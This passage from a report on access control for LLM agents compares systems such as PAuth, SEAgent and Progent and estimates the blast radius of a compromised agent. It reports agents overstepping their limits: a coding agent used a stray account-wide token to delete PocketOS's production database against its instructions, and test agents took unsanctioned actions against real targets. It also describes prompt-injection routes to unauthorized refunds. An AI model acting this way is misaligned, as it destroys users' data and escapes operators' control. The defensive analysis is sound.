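The same permissions work for agents that use a browser, because developers also map the elements of their web pages to resources. Viewing an event on a calendar page then requires the same permission as fetching it through an API. This is one answer to the problem Christodorescu and colleagues raised about mouse clicks, but every site has to do the mapping.

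Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A in two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The case studies show that developers can express useful permissions in this form, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed or tasks are completed. Sharma and Grossman also give an example of what the permissions can miss. An agent that may read only this week's calendar can infer something about next week from an event marked "weekly".

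### Deriving the expected call from the request

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose in place of scopes, treats the user's request itself as the authorization. Each tool server works out which calls the request implies and compares them with the calls it receives. Suppose Dana submits the signed request "Refund the duplicate charge on ticket 70412 to the customer who paid it":

1. Every tool server receives her request and the descriptions of all the tools.
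2. A language model at the payment server translates the request into a short program. It sees neither the ticket nor the web, so an instruction hidden there can't reach it.
3. Ordinary code reduces the program to a "slice", a formula for the one call that the payment server should expect.
4. As the agent works, each server signs its results together with a record of how it obtained them. The signed result is called an envelope.
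5. The agent calls issue_refund and attaches the envelopes. The payment server checks the signatures, calculates the expected customer and amount, and compares them with the call.

The slice might look roughly like this:

```text
let customer = read_ticket("70412").customer
let charge   = search_customer(customer).duplicate_charge
assert charge exists
issue_refund(customer, charge.amount)
```

A refund of 48 dollars to c-118 matches the formula, but a refund of 49 dollars does not, so the payment server asks Dana about it. Unlike the Cedar rule, PAuth gets the exact amount without anyone setting a limit. Dana approves only one sentence and doesn't have to check each value.

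To test this, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench from AgentDojo and a new set of shopping tasks. It has 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that depart from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main runs, and three other models did it on parts of the test. PAuth caught all 634 calls.

With the original wording, it let 71 of the 100 tasks finish without asking the user. The other 29 were too vague or relied on instructions stored elsewhere. After the researchers rewrote them with explicit values, it let all 100 finish without asking.

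In the paper, "blocked" means that the user sees a question, so someone who always clicks "yes" would still approve a bad call. The researchers also constructed the 634 calls directly, so the calls test the checker thoroughly but don't measure how often real attacks succeed.

Vague requests are likely to be the main difficulty in practice. Support staff write requests like "sort out this ticket", which implies no particular customer or amount. PAuth would then ask Dana about the refund, or the agent would have to propose a more exact request for her to confirm. Every tool server also needs a language model and can read the full request, which a tenant may not want to share with outside tools.

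### Tracking data on its way to a tool

All the rules described so far could allow a refund that a ticket's author had persuaded the agent to issue. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that also checks what influenced the call. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system imposes rules that an agent cannot change.

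Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance, and SEAgent doesn't calculate it. Each agent, tool and database has fixed labels, and SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between them. Its policies specify which paths to allow, which to block and which to refer to the user.

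On the support platform, read_ticket could have the label "outside text" and issue_refund the label "moves money". A rule could then require a person's approval whenever information from an "outside text" tool reaches a "moves money" tool. Approval would be required for a refund prompted by the persuasive complaint from c-118, but also for every legitimate refund, since each of them starts with a ticket. The privilege-dropping rule that David C cites has the same drawback.

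SEAgent also tracks information passed between agents, so its rules would still apply to the billing helper that paid Ben's refund, even if the helper had its own credential. Ji and colleagues criticize several earlier systems, including Progent, for focusing on single exchanges between an agent and a tool.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in tests that included the InjecAgent and AgentDojo collections. On separate tests of ordinary work, the agent completed about as many tasks with SEAgent as without it. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates applications from one another, reduced task success by up to 34%. The absence of successful attacks is encouraging, but it depends on correct labels. The researchers also assume that tools come from a trusted source and that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to. That second assumption excludes an agent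 that refunds dozens of similar charges on its own initiative.

The systems differ most in who writes the policy:

| System | Who writes the policy | What it checks | Tests | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, from the user's request; people can add fixed rules | Tool and arguments | AgentDojo and ASB, mainly with GPT-4o | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same |
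| AC4A | Developers describe resources; users grant permissions | Resource and action | Two case studies | No rate | No rate |
| PAuth | A model at each tool server, from the signed request | Tool, arguments and their origin | AuthBench, mainly with GPT-4.1 | Caught 634 of 634 constructed calls | 71 of 100 tasks needed no question; 100 after rewriting |
| SEAgent | People set labels and rules in advance | Path from sources to tools | InjecAgent and AgentDojo for attacks; API-Bank and AWS for ordinary work | No attack succeeded | About the same |
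| Redpanda prototype | The data's owner; agent builders can only narrow it | Call, arguments and returned data | Simulated Jira and ServiceNow, four models | Failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2% | Fulfilled requests fell from 79.1% to 60.9%; safe, useful work rose |

The tests counted different things, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. For example, the one-percentage-point difference between SEAgent and Progent doesn't show that SEAgent is better.

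### When a derived policy is wrong

When a model derives too narrow a policy from a request, the agent can't finish its work or has to keep asking for approval. PAuth's 29 vague tasks are the clearest example. This mistake is fairly safe, but it encourages people to approve everything.

A policy that is too broad is harder to notice because the agent still completes its task. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools, and the model had included them in the policy. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have spotted these tools without knowing which ones to trust.

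Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors in PAuth are nearly always harmless. They say a wrong formula would permit a bad call only if it happened to match the attacker's account number or amount. This argument is convincing for operands but less so for conditions. If the model left out the line "assert charge exists" and took the amount from some other payment, the formula would permit a refund that wasn't owed, without any chance match. Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and found none wrong, but the tasks were short and mostly clear.

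Injected text is also a danger when the policy can change during a run. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may relax its limits when a tool's result contains an attack. The solver in the current version of Progent detects any such relaxation, so the warning now applies mainly to installations that approve relaxations automatically. The paper also notes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

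Shi and colleagues tested that case with three kinds of attack on the update step, including instructions for the model to permit the tools the attacker needed. Attack success rose only slightly. This is reassuring, although a determined attacker would try far more than three methods.

PAuth keeps injected text away from the model that writes the formula, but the text can still get in when the agent rewords a request. If a request refers to an address in a file, the agent may read the file, insert the address and show the user the new wording. An attacker who controls the file can then supply the address. PAuth highlights the inserted value, and Sharma and colleagues treat careful review by the user as one of the system's trust assumptions.

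Parkinson and colleagues suggest starting an agent with a small set of permissions and letting it borrow more for a limited time by drawing on a budget that refills. The model would see how much of the budget each option uses, which might influence its choices. Some influence seems needed, because in a 544-scenario test that they cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

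The price would rise steeply near a forbidden combination. One of their limits prevents a session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If a session already has k of the three properties, the price is multiplied by

s = 1 / (1 − k/3)

This gives 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and no budget allows a third. The session keeps a property after the permission ends, because the model has already read the data.

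The support agent has all three properties, since it reads tickets, looks up customers and sends email. This limit would rule it out in its present form. The platform would have to split the work, as it already does at night, when the agent only drafts refunds for Dana to approve. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and nobody knows yet whether models would respond sensibly to the prices.

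### Do agents make fixed permissions obsolete?

TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete* argues that roles and attribute-based rules can't keep up with programs that reason. Its author is the co-founder and chief technology officer of Token Security, which sells security for the identities of software and AI agents. He benefits commercially if customers find their existing controls inadequate, which is a reason to check the examples closely.

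In one example, an agent assigned to reduce cloud costs deletes logs that the company needs for audits. The author presents this as a failure of fixed permissions, but it looks more like a missing rule. Forbidding the agent to delete audit logs would prevent it, whatever the agent's reasoning.

In the other main example, which is stronger, a sales assistant has no access to personal data but combines activity logs, support tickets and purchases to list specific people who may cancel their subscriptions. Every lookup follows the rules, yet together they produce a list the company meant to rule out. The four reconstructed values in the test by Millstone and colleagues are real cases of the same problem. However, a policy that examines calls one at a time would miss it too, so the example counts as much against the newer systems as against roles.

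The article recommends decisions that adapt to context while the agent runs. Adaptive rules do have an advantage, since a fixed role for the support agent has to cover every ticket it might ever receive. The best reply is that someone still has to limit the damage when the adaptive layer makes a mistake. Let F be the calls that a fixed policy permits and D the calls that a model's policy for the current task permits. If the platform requires both, the agent can make only the calls in

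F ∩ D

If injected text leads the model to add a 900-dollar refund to D, the fixed 200-dollar limit still blocks it. F can't fix a D that is too narrow, but that mistake causes delay rather than financial loss. The fixed layer can't replace the adaptive one either. Sharma and colleagues point out that a 500-dollar spending limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay 499 dollars when its user said 100.

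Several of the adaptive systems have their own fixed outer limit. In Millstone and colleagues' system, it is the data owner's policy. In Parkinson and colleagues' system, it is an "envelope" that only the agent's owner can change. Progent uses "generic policies", which people write and which stay the same for every task.

Progent checks each call against the generic policy first, and uses the task's policy only if the generic policy neither allows nor forbids the call. If a generic policy allows read_ticket and doesn't mention issue_refund, the task's policy can still allow refunds of any size. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy can never allow more than the generic one, but under their algorithm this holds only for calls that the generic policy explicitly forbids.

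A generic "allow" also overrides a narrower rule for the task. If the tenant allowed search_customer for all tasks because it only reads data, the model's policy could no longer restrict the agent to the customer on the ticket, and the agent could again read all 10,000 records. A tenant that uses Progent should therefore write limits that must hold for every task as prohibitions, such as "forbid issue_refund when the amount is over 200 dollars", and test them with a task policy that allows everything.

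## How much damage a compromised agent can do

A rule that forbids refunds over 200 dollars blocks the 900-dollar refund hidden in ticket 70412, but still allows a 200-dollar refund on each of the next thousand tickets. To estimate the total loss, a tenant also needs to know how fast the agent can work and how soon somebody would stop it.

The blast radius of a principal is everything it could read, change or spend if it were compromised. For an agent, this depends on which records and accounts its credential lets it access, what the agent is allowed to do with them, how fast it can act, and how long the credential keeps working.

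### Records and refunds on the support platform

The platform could give the agent's runtime any of four credentials. A credential shared by the whole platform reaches 500,000 customer records, and one for a single tenant reaches 10,000. If tenant 7 assigned each staff member, say, 400 customers, a token limited to one staff member's customers would reach 400 records. A token for one ticket reaches one record.

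A thief also needs time to read the records. If N is the number of records within reach, r the number the thief can read per second and T the time in seconds that the credential works, then

records exposed = min(N, r × T)

At one record per second, the result is:

| Credential | After one minute | After one hour | After ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform | 60 | 3,600 | 500,000 |
| One tenant | 60 | 3,600 | 10,000 |
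| One staff member | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| One ticket | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the first 2 hours and 47 minutes, the thief gets no more from the platform's credential than from the tenant's. Short-lived tokens look very effective here only because the thief is slow. If the credential also allows a bulk export, every row reaches its maximum within minutes, so it makes sense to look for export functions before deciding whether a token should last ten minutes or an hour.

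For refunds, let v be the largest refund allowed, q the number of refunds per hour and T the time in hours:

loss = v × q × T

At 200 dollars and 30 refunds an hour, the tenant loses 6,000 dollars in an hour and 1.44 million in ten days. Most of this might go to customers who have nothing to do with the attack, so the attacker could end up with little of it, but the tenant has still paid out the money. With a cap of B dollars a day for d days, the formula becomes

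loss = min(v × q × T, B × d)

and a cap of 500 dollars a day holds the ten-day loss to 5,000 dollars. Other changes help less:

| Change | Loss in the first hour | Loss in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Lower the largest refund to $50 | $1,500 | $360,000 |
| Allow 5 refunds an hour | $1,000 | $240,000 |
| Cut off the credential after one hour | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Cap refunds at $500 a day | $500 | $5,000 |

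The cap works even if nobody notices the attack, whereas cutting off the credential after an hour requires somebody to notice within the hour.

A cap also blocks legitimate refunds. If Dana handles 30 double charges a day at 48 dollars each, she needs to refund 1,440 dollars, and the 500-dollar cap would stop her after the tenth refund. The tenant could apply that cap only to refunds that no person has checked, and set a higher one for those that Dana approves individually. An attacker could still use up the lower cap every morning, which would be a nuisance, but a person could handle the remaining refunds.

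The payment server should keep one refund counter per tenant and cap the total at 500 dollars over a rolling 24 hours. If each one-minute refund token had its own 500-dollar allowance, an attacker would get a new allowance every minute. A separate counter for each run or sub-agent has much the same weakness. A counter that resets at midnight allows 500 dollars just before midnight and another 500 just after. Even with this limit, someone with a platform-wide credential could take 500 dollars from each of 50 tenants, or 25,000 dollars a day, so the platform may also want an overall cap.

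The controls from earlier sections each change a different part of the calculation:

| Part of the calculation | Controls that change it |
|---|---|
| Records and accounts within reach | Tenant and ownership checks; separate credentials for each tenant; tokens for one ticket |
| Allowed actions | Roles, scopes and rules on a call's arguments |
| Speed | Limits on calls per hour; no access to bulk exports |
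| Total | Daily caps; a maximum number of uses |
| Time | Expiry, revocation and alerts |

A tenant that improves only one row of the table may gain very little. Narrowing the agent's scopes doesn't slow the refunds it can still issue, and role assignments don't limit a stolen API key if the service doesn't check roles for keys.

### Expiry, refresh tokens and revocation

Expiry limits the loss from a stolen token even if nobody notices the theft. At 30 refunds an hour, a stolen one-hour token can cost the tenant up to 6,000 dollars. A one-minute token allows a single refund, because refunds are two minutes apart. With a 24-hour token, as in the sample values from Parecki and colleagues, the loss could reach 144,000 dollars.

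These limits hold only if the thief can't get another token. A thief with a stolen refresh token can keep renewing even a one-minute access token, often for weeks or months. The authorization server should require the runtime's own secret for each renewal. This stops a thief who found only the refresh token in a log, but probably not one who broke into the server that stores both. Some authorization servers replace the refresh token at each use and cancel the old one. If the thief and the runtime both present the same refresh token, the server can detect the reuse and cancel the whole series.

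Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. A tool server that checks only the access token won't notice the change, so

T = time until someone revokes access + remaining life of the access token

The tool server can remove most of the second term by checking with the authorization server on each call that the token is still active, a procedure called introspection. The extra lookup is negligible at 30 refunds an hour, but it might matter for a search tool that handles thousands of calls a minute.

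Whoever responds to a theft also has to find every credential involved. Revoking Dana's token does not generally cancel tokens the runtime obtained by exchanging it, and a static API key has no expiry date. The security company Material Security notes in an article it contributed to The Hacker News that OAuth grants outlast events people assume will end them. An application can keep its access after the employee who connected it changes her password or leaves the company.

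### When a user loses a role during a run

Suppose Dana starts a run on 40 double charges at 2 p.m., and the agent settles one every two minutes. At 2:10, with five refunds paid, her employer removes her refund role. What happens to the other 35 depends on the design:

| Source of the runtime's authority | Refunds after 2:10 |
|---|---|
| A one-hour token that Dana received at 2:00 | Up to 25 more, until 3:00 |
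| One-minute tokens, with a role lookup at each exchange | At most one more |
| A role lookup at every call | None |
| The agent's own service account | All 35 |

The second and third designs respond to a role change only once the role lookup reflects it. OpenAI warns that role changes can take up to 30 minutes to spread. On a platform with that delay, the agent could pay another 15 refunds before the lookup returned the correct role.

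Surapani and colleagues call the general problem authorization decay, meaning that a call that was proper early in a run may be improper later. Expiry handles only part of it, because a token can still be valid after the task is complete or the user has changed the instructions. They suggest limiting the number of uses, having the system authorize the run again at checkpoints, and revoking access after events such as the loss of a role.

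After refusing new refunds, the runtime still has to either stop the run or let it continue. If the run stops between a refund and the email that explains it, a customer receives money without an explanation. If the run continues with Dana's remaining permissions, the model still has the records it read earlier and can put them in an email. When Dana has only moved to another department, the runtime could finish the current ticket's email and pass the other tickets to a colleague. When her employer suspects misconduct or a stolen account, the runtime should stop everything at the next call and delete the conversation.

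To do this, the platform has to track which runs depend on Dana's authority, including helpers and queued jobs. It could store her user ID with each one and check for a suspension before every call. Surapani and colleagues list cancelling sub-agents, cached data and pending calls among the unsolved problems. The problem seems manageable on one platform with its own queue, but it is much harder when a helper runs at another company that is never told about the lost role.

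### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates it from August 8 to at least August 18. Google's threat-intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations. That figure may include organizations that lost nothing, and Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers".

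The attackers did not have to trick the chat agent. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Material Security's article suggests phishing instead, but Salesloft's confirmation is better evidence.

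The internet company Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift on its website, published a detailed timeline of what the attacker did in its Salesforce account (times in UTC):

| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12, 22:14 | The attacker logs in with the stolen credential and lists the kinds of data available |
| 13–14 | The attacker studies the support cases, counts accounts and users, and looks up the limits on API use |
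| 16 | The attacker counts the support cases |
| 17, 11:11 | A bulk export copies the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds |
| 17, 11:15 | The attacker deletes the export job to hide it |
| 20 | Salesloft revokes the connections between Drift and Salesforce |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The attacker's access was revoked three days after the export. An access token that lasted an hour would have been long enough, since the export took less than four minutes. Faster expiry would have helped only if the attacker could not renew the token, and even then the token would have had to expire within those four minutes. The attacker had also checked the API limits in advance, which Cloudflare believes was to avoid detection. An ordinary rate limit does little against someone who knows the limit and can take everything in one job.

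Reach and allowed actions offered more room for improvement. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. That job may well have required creating cases or reading some of them, but probably not exporting the text of all of them. Without permission for bulk exports, the attacker would have had to make far more requests over a longer time. Cloudflare also recommends restricting such connections to known network addresses, which would have blocked logins from the attacker's rented cloud servers.

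The attack on Google Workspace shows the benefit of limiting what a token can reach. The attacker also had tokens for Drift's email connection to Workspace, and used them on August 9 to read email from a very small number of accounts. Larsen and colleagues say that these tokens could open only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same company.

The damage can also extend beyond the stolen records. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker searched them for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had apparently pasted into support requests. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious use. The support platform's tickets probably contain similar secrets, so the 10,000 records in the calculation are a minimum estimate of the damage. Removing anything that looks like a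 key before storing a ticket would make the ticket less useful to an attacker.

Separate credentials for each customer didn't protect these companies, because the attacker obtained many of the credentials from one place. Salesloft was in much the same position as the support company, whose credential store would hold keys for all 50 tenants.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The founder said the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It found another token and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway,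 the company that hosted the database.

PocketOS had created that token to manage custom web domains, according to Notebookcheck, and the agent found it in an unrelated file. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms that the token covered the user's whole account, the broadest kind Railway offers. Customers can also create tokens for one workspace or one project, and narrow a project token to one environment. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but Railway's interface didn't make clear which one to choose.

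This is only partly convincing. A token for the staging environment should have protected the production database if the volume belonged to production alone. But the company wanted the token for domains, and its customers' domains presumably pointed to production. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in which resources they cover, so a production token could still have deleted the volume. A permission to change only domains would have prevented the loss. Railway's OAuth connections for outside applications do have more detailed permissions.

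The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it deleted the volume anyway. When asked afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the episode shows that a rule in the prompt did not protect the volume once the agent had a token that allowed the deletion.

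Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data when a person deleted a volume in its dashboard, but destroyed it immediately when the deletion came through the API. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data about two days later. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

The waiting period gives people a chance to undo an action, which the blast-radius formulas don't account for. If the support platform held each refund for an hour before paying it, somebody who noticed an attack in that hour could cancel up to 30 refunds worth $6,000. The platform could also hold outgoing email for a few minutes. Nothing similar exists for reading data, because nobody can take back a record once an attacker has read it.

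A second report is much weaker evidence. In the Railway forum thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo says that Railway's built-in agent deleted a database and its disk after a request to analyze a connection error. No reply in the thread confirms this, and Abdelwahab says the built-in agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. If it happened as described, read-only access would have prevented the deletion, and analyzing an error doesn't require permission to delete anything.

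Agents can also cause trouble without finding a stray token. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents it was testing had targeted real people and organizations on the internet. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, which adds that no real-world harm was thought to have followed. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, interprets this as a case of access broader than the task. The test conditions make 10 in 122 a poor estimate of how often ordinary agents would act this way, but the interpretation seems right, because nobody has listed everything an agent can reach when it has access to the whole internet.

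The support platform's runtime keeps credentials away from the model, as Bhushan recommends. This is harder when an agent runs on a developer's own machine, because the agent can often read the same files as the developer. Deleting old tokens from those files may limit the damage from a compromised agent more than adding another line to its instructions.

### What companies say about their own agents

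Surveys suggest that many companies have left the easy parts of this work undone, though security vendors produced most of the figures.

Token Security, whose co-founder argued that agents make access control obsolete, found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had live credentials. It also found that 51% of the chatbots' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. The company's chief executive discusses these results in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, which omits the number of chatbots studied. The percentages may describe Token Security's customers better than companies in general.

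Unused chatbots would deserve attention even if their true share were half as large. An unused agent does no work for the company, but a thief could do as much damage with its credential as with that of an agent in daily use, and the theft may go unnoticed for longer because no one is watching the agent. Revoking credentials after, say, 30 days without use would cause little disruption, since an administrator can issue a new one in a few minutes if somebody needs the agent again.

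*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The gap is plausible, since a company may log every API call under one service account and still be unable to tell which agent or user initiated it. The comments on the results come from a vice-president at Illumio, a security company, so it seems sensible to treat this as a vendor's survey too unless its sponsor turns out to be independent.

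Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least popular choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, which PocketOS had also relied on, ranked near the top. The Illumio vice-president says this is because companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better and then rarely do.

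Similarly, Material Security found in its research that 80% of security leaders called unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk, while 45% of organizations did nothing to monitor them at scale and 33% used manual methods such as spreadsheets. Material Security sells a product that monitors grants, and its article doesn't give a sample size.

### Harm that permissions allow

An agent can do damage without exceeding its permissions. In the Help Net Security interview, Token Security's chief executive describes a support system with several agents. Someone files a ticket claiming to be locked out of an administrator account and asking for new credentials. The first agent copies the account number from the ticket and passes on the task, and another agent, which is allowed to reset any account, carries it out. Each call is valid, but nobody has checked that the person who filed the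 ticket owns the account. An alert for suspicious logins wouldn't help, because the agents are using their own accounts as usual.

The problem in that example is a missing permission, which an ownership check would fix. Other harms can't be prevented by adding a check like this. For example, a support agent needs only read_ticket and send_email to tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use, and it needs the same tools to give a correct answer. A permission system can restrict who receives an email and how many the agent sends, but it can't check whether the advice is true. The tenant could have a person approve messages about safety, or give the agent approved text for them.

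Harmful combinations of allowed calls are also difficult. The platform can write a rule for a well-known pair such as search_customer and send_email, but other combinations are harder to anticipate. Suppose the platform gives staff a tool that returns only totals, to protect individual customers, and a clerk asks for two of them:

- refunds to all customers this month: 84,310 dollars
- refunds to all customers except c-118: 84,262 dollars

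The difference between the two totals shows that c-118 received 48 dollars. Database researchers have known about such attacks for decades. A tool can refuse to give totals that differ by only one person, but it then has to keep a record of earlier questions, and two clerks can get around this by asking one question each. Agents make the problem worse because people use them to combine information from different places.

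Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten families of mechanisms, from OAuth to sandboxing, and found none that limits how much an agent may learn in total relative to its task. Two families, information-flow control and provenance tokens (signed records of where data came from), partly address the problem. These findings apply only to the 89 sources in the review, so a solution may exist elsewhere. For now, the practical defence is to give an agent access to fewer sources of data, which also makes it less useful.

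Finally, every number in the blast-radius calculation assumes that the software enforcing the limit works. A one-ticket token reaches one record only while the server compares the ticket in the token with the one in the request:

| Failed check | Records that a one-ticket token reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Ticket | 10,000 |
| Ticket and tenant | 500,000 |

Asana's 2025 fault was in the separation between tenants, and PocketOS lost its database because a safeguard covered the dashboard but not the API. Administrators testing a limit should therefore try every route to the same action, including old endpoints that only scripts still use.

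Where the check takes place affects how it can fail. Surapani and colleagues compare six locations, from a guard beside the model to the service that owns the data. A check close to the model can use the task and the text that led to a call, but an agent can bypass it if there is another way to call the tool. A check at the service is much harder to bypass, but it may be able to identify only the credential's owner. The researchers therefore recommend checks in several places.

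On the support platform, the runtime should check the customer and the ticket, because it tracks which task the agent is working on. The daily cap doesn't depend on the task, so it should be enforced as close as possible to the point where money leaves the account. If the payment provider lets each tenant limit its own account, a cap of 500 dollars a day on the account the agent uses for unchecked refunds would still hold if both the runtime and the payment server failed.
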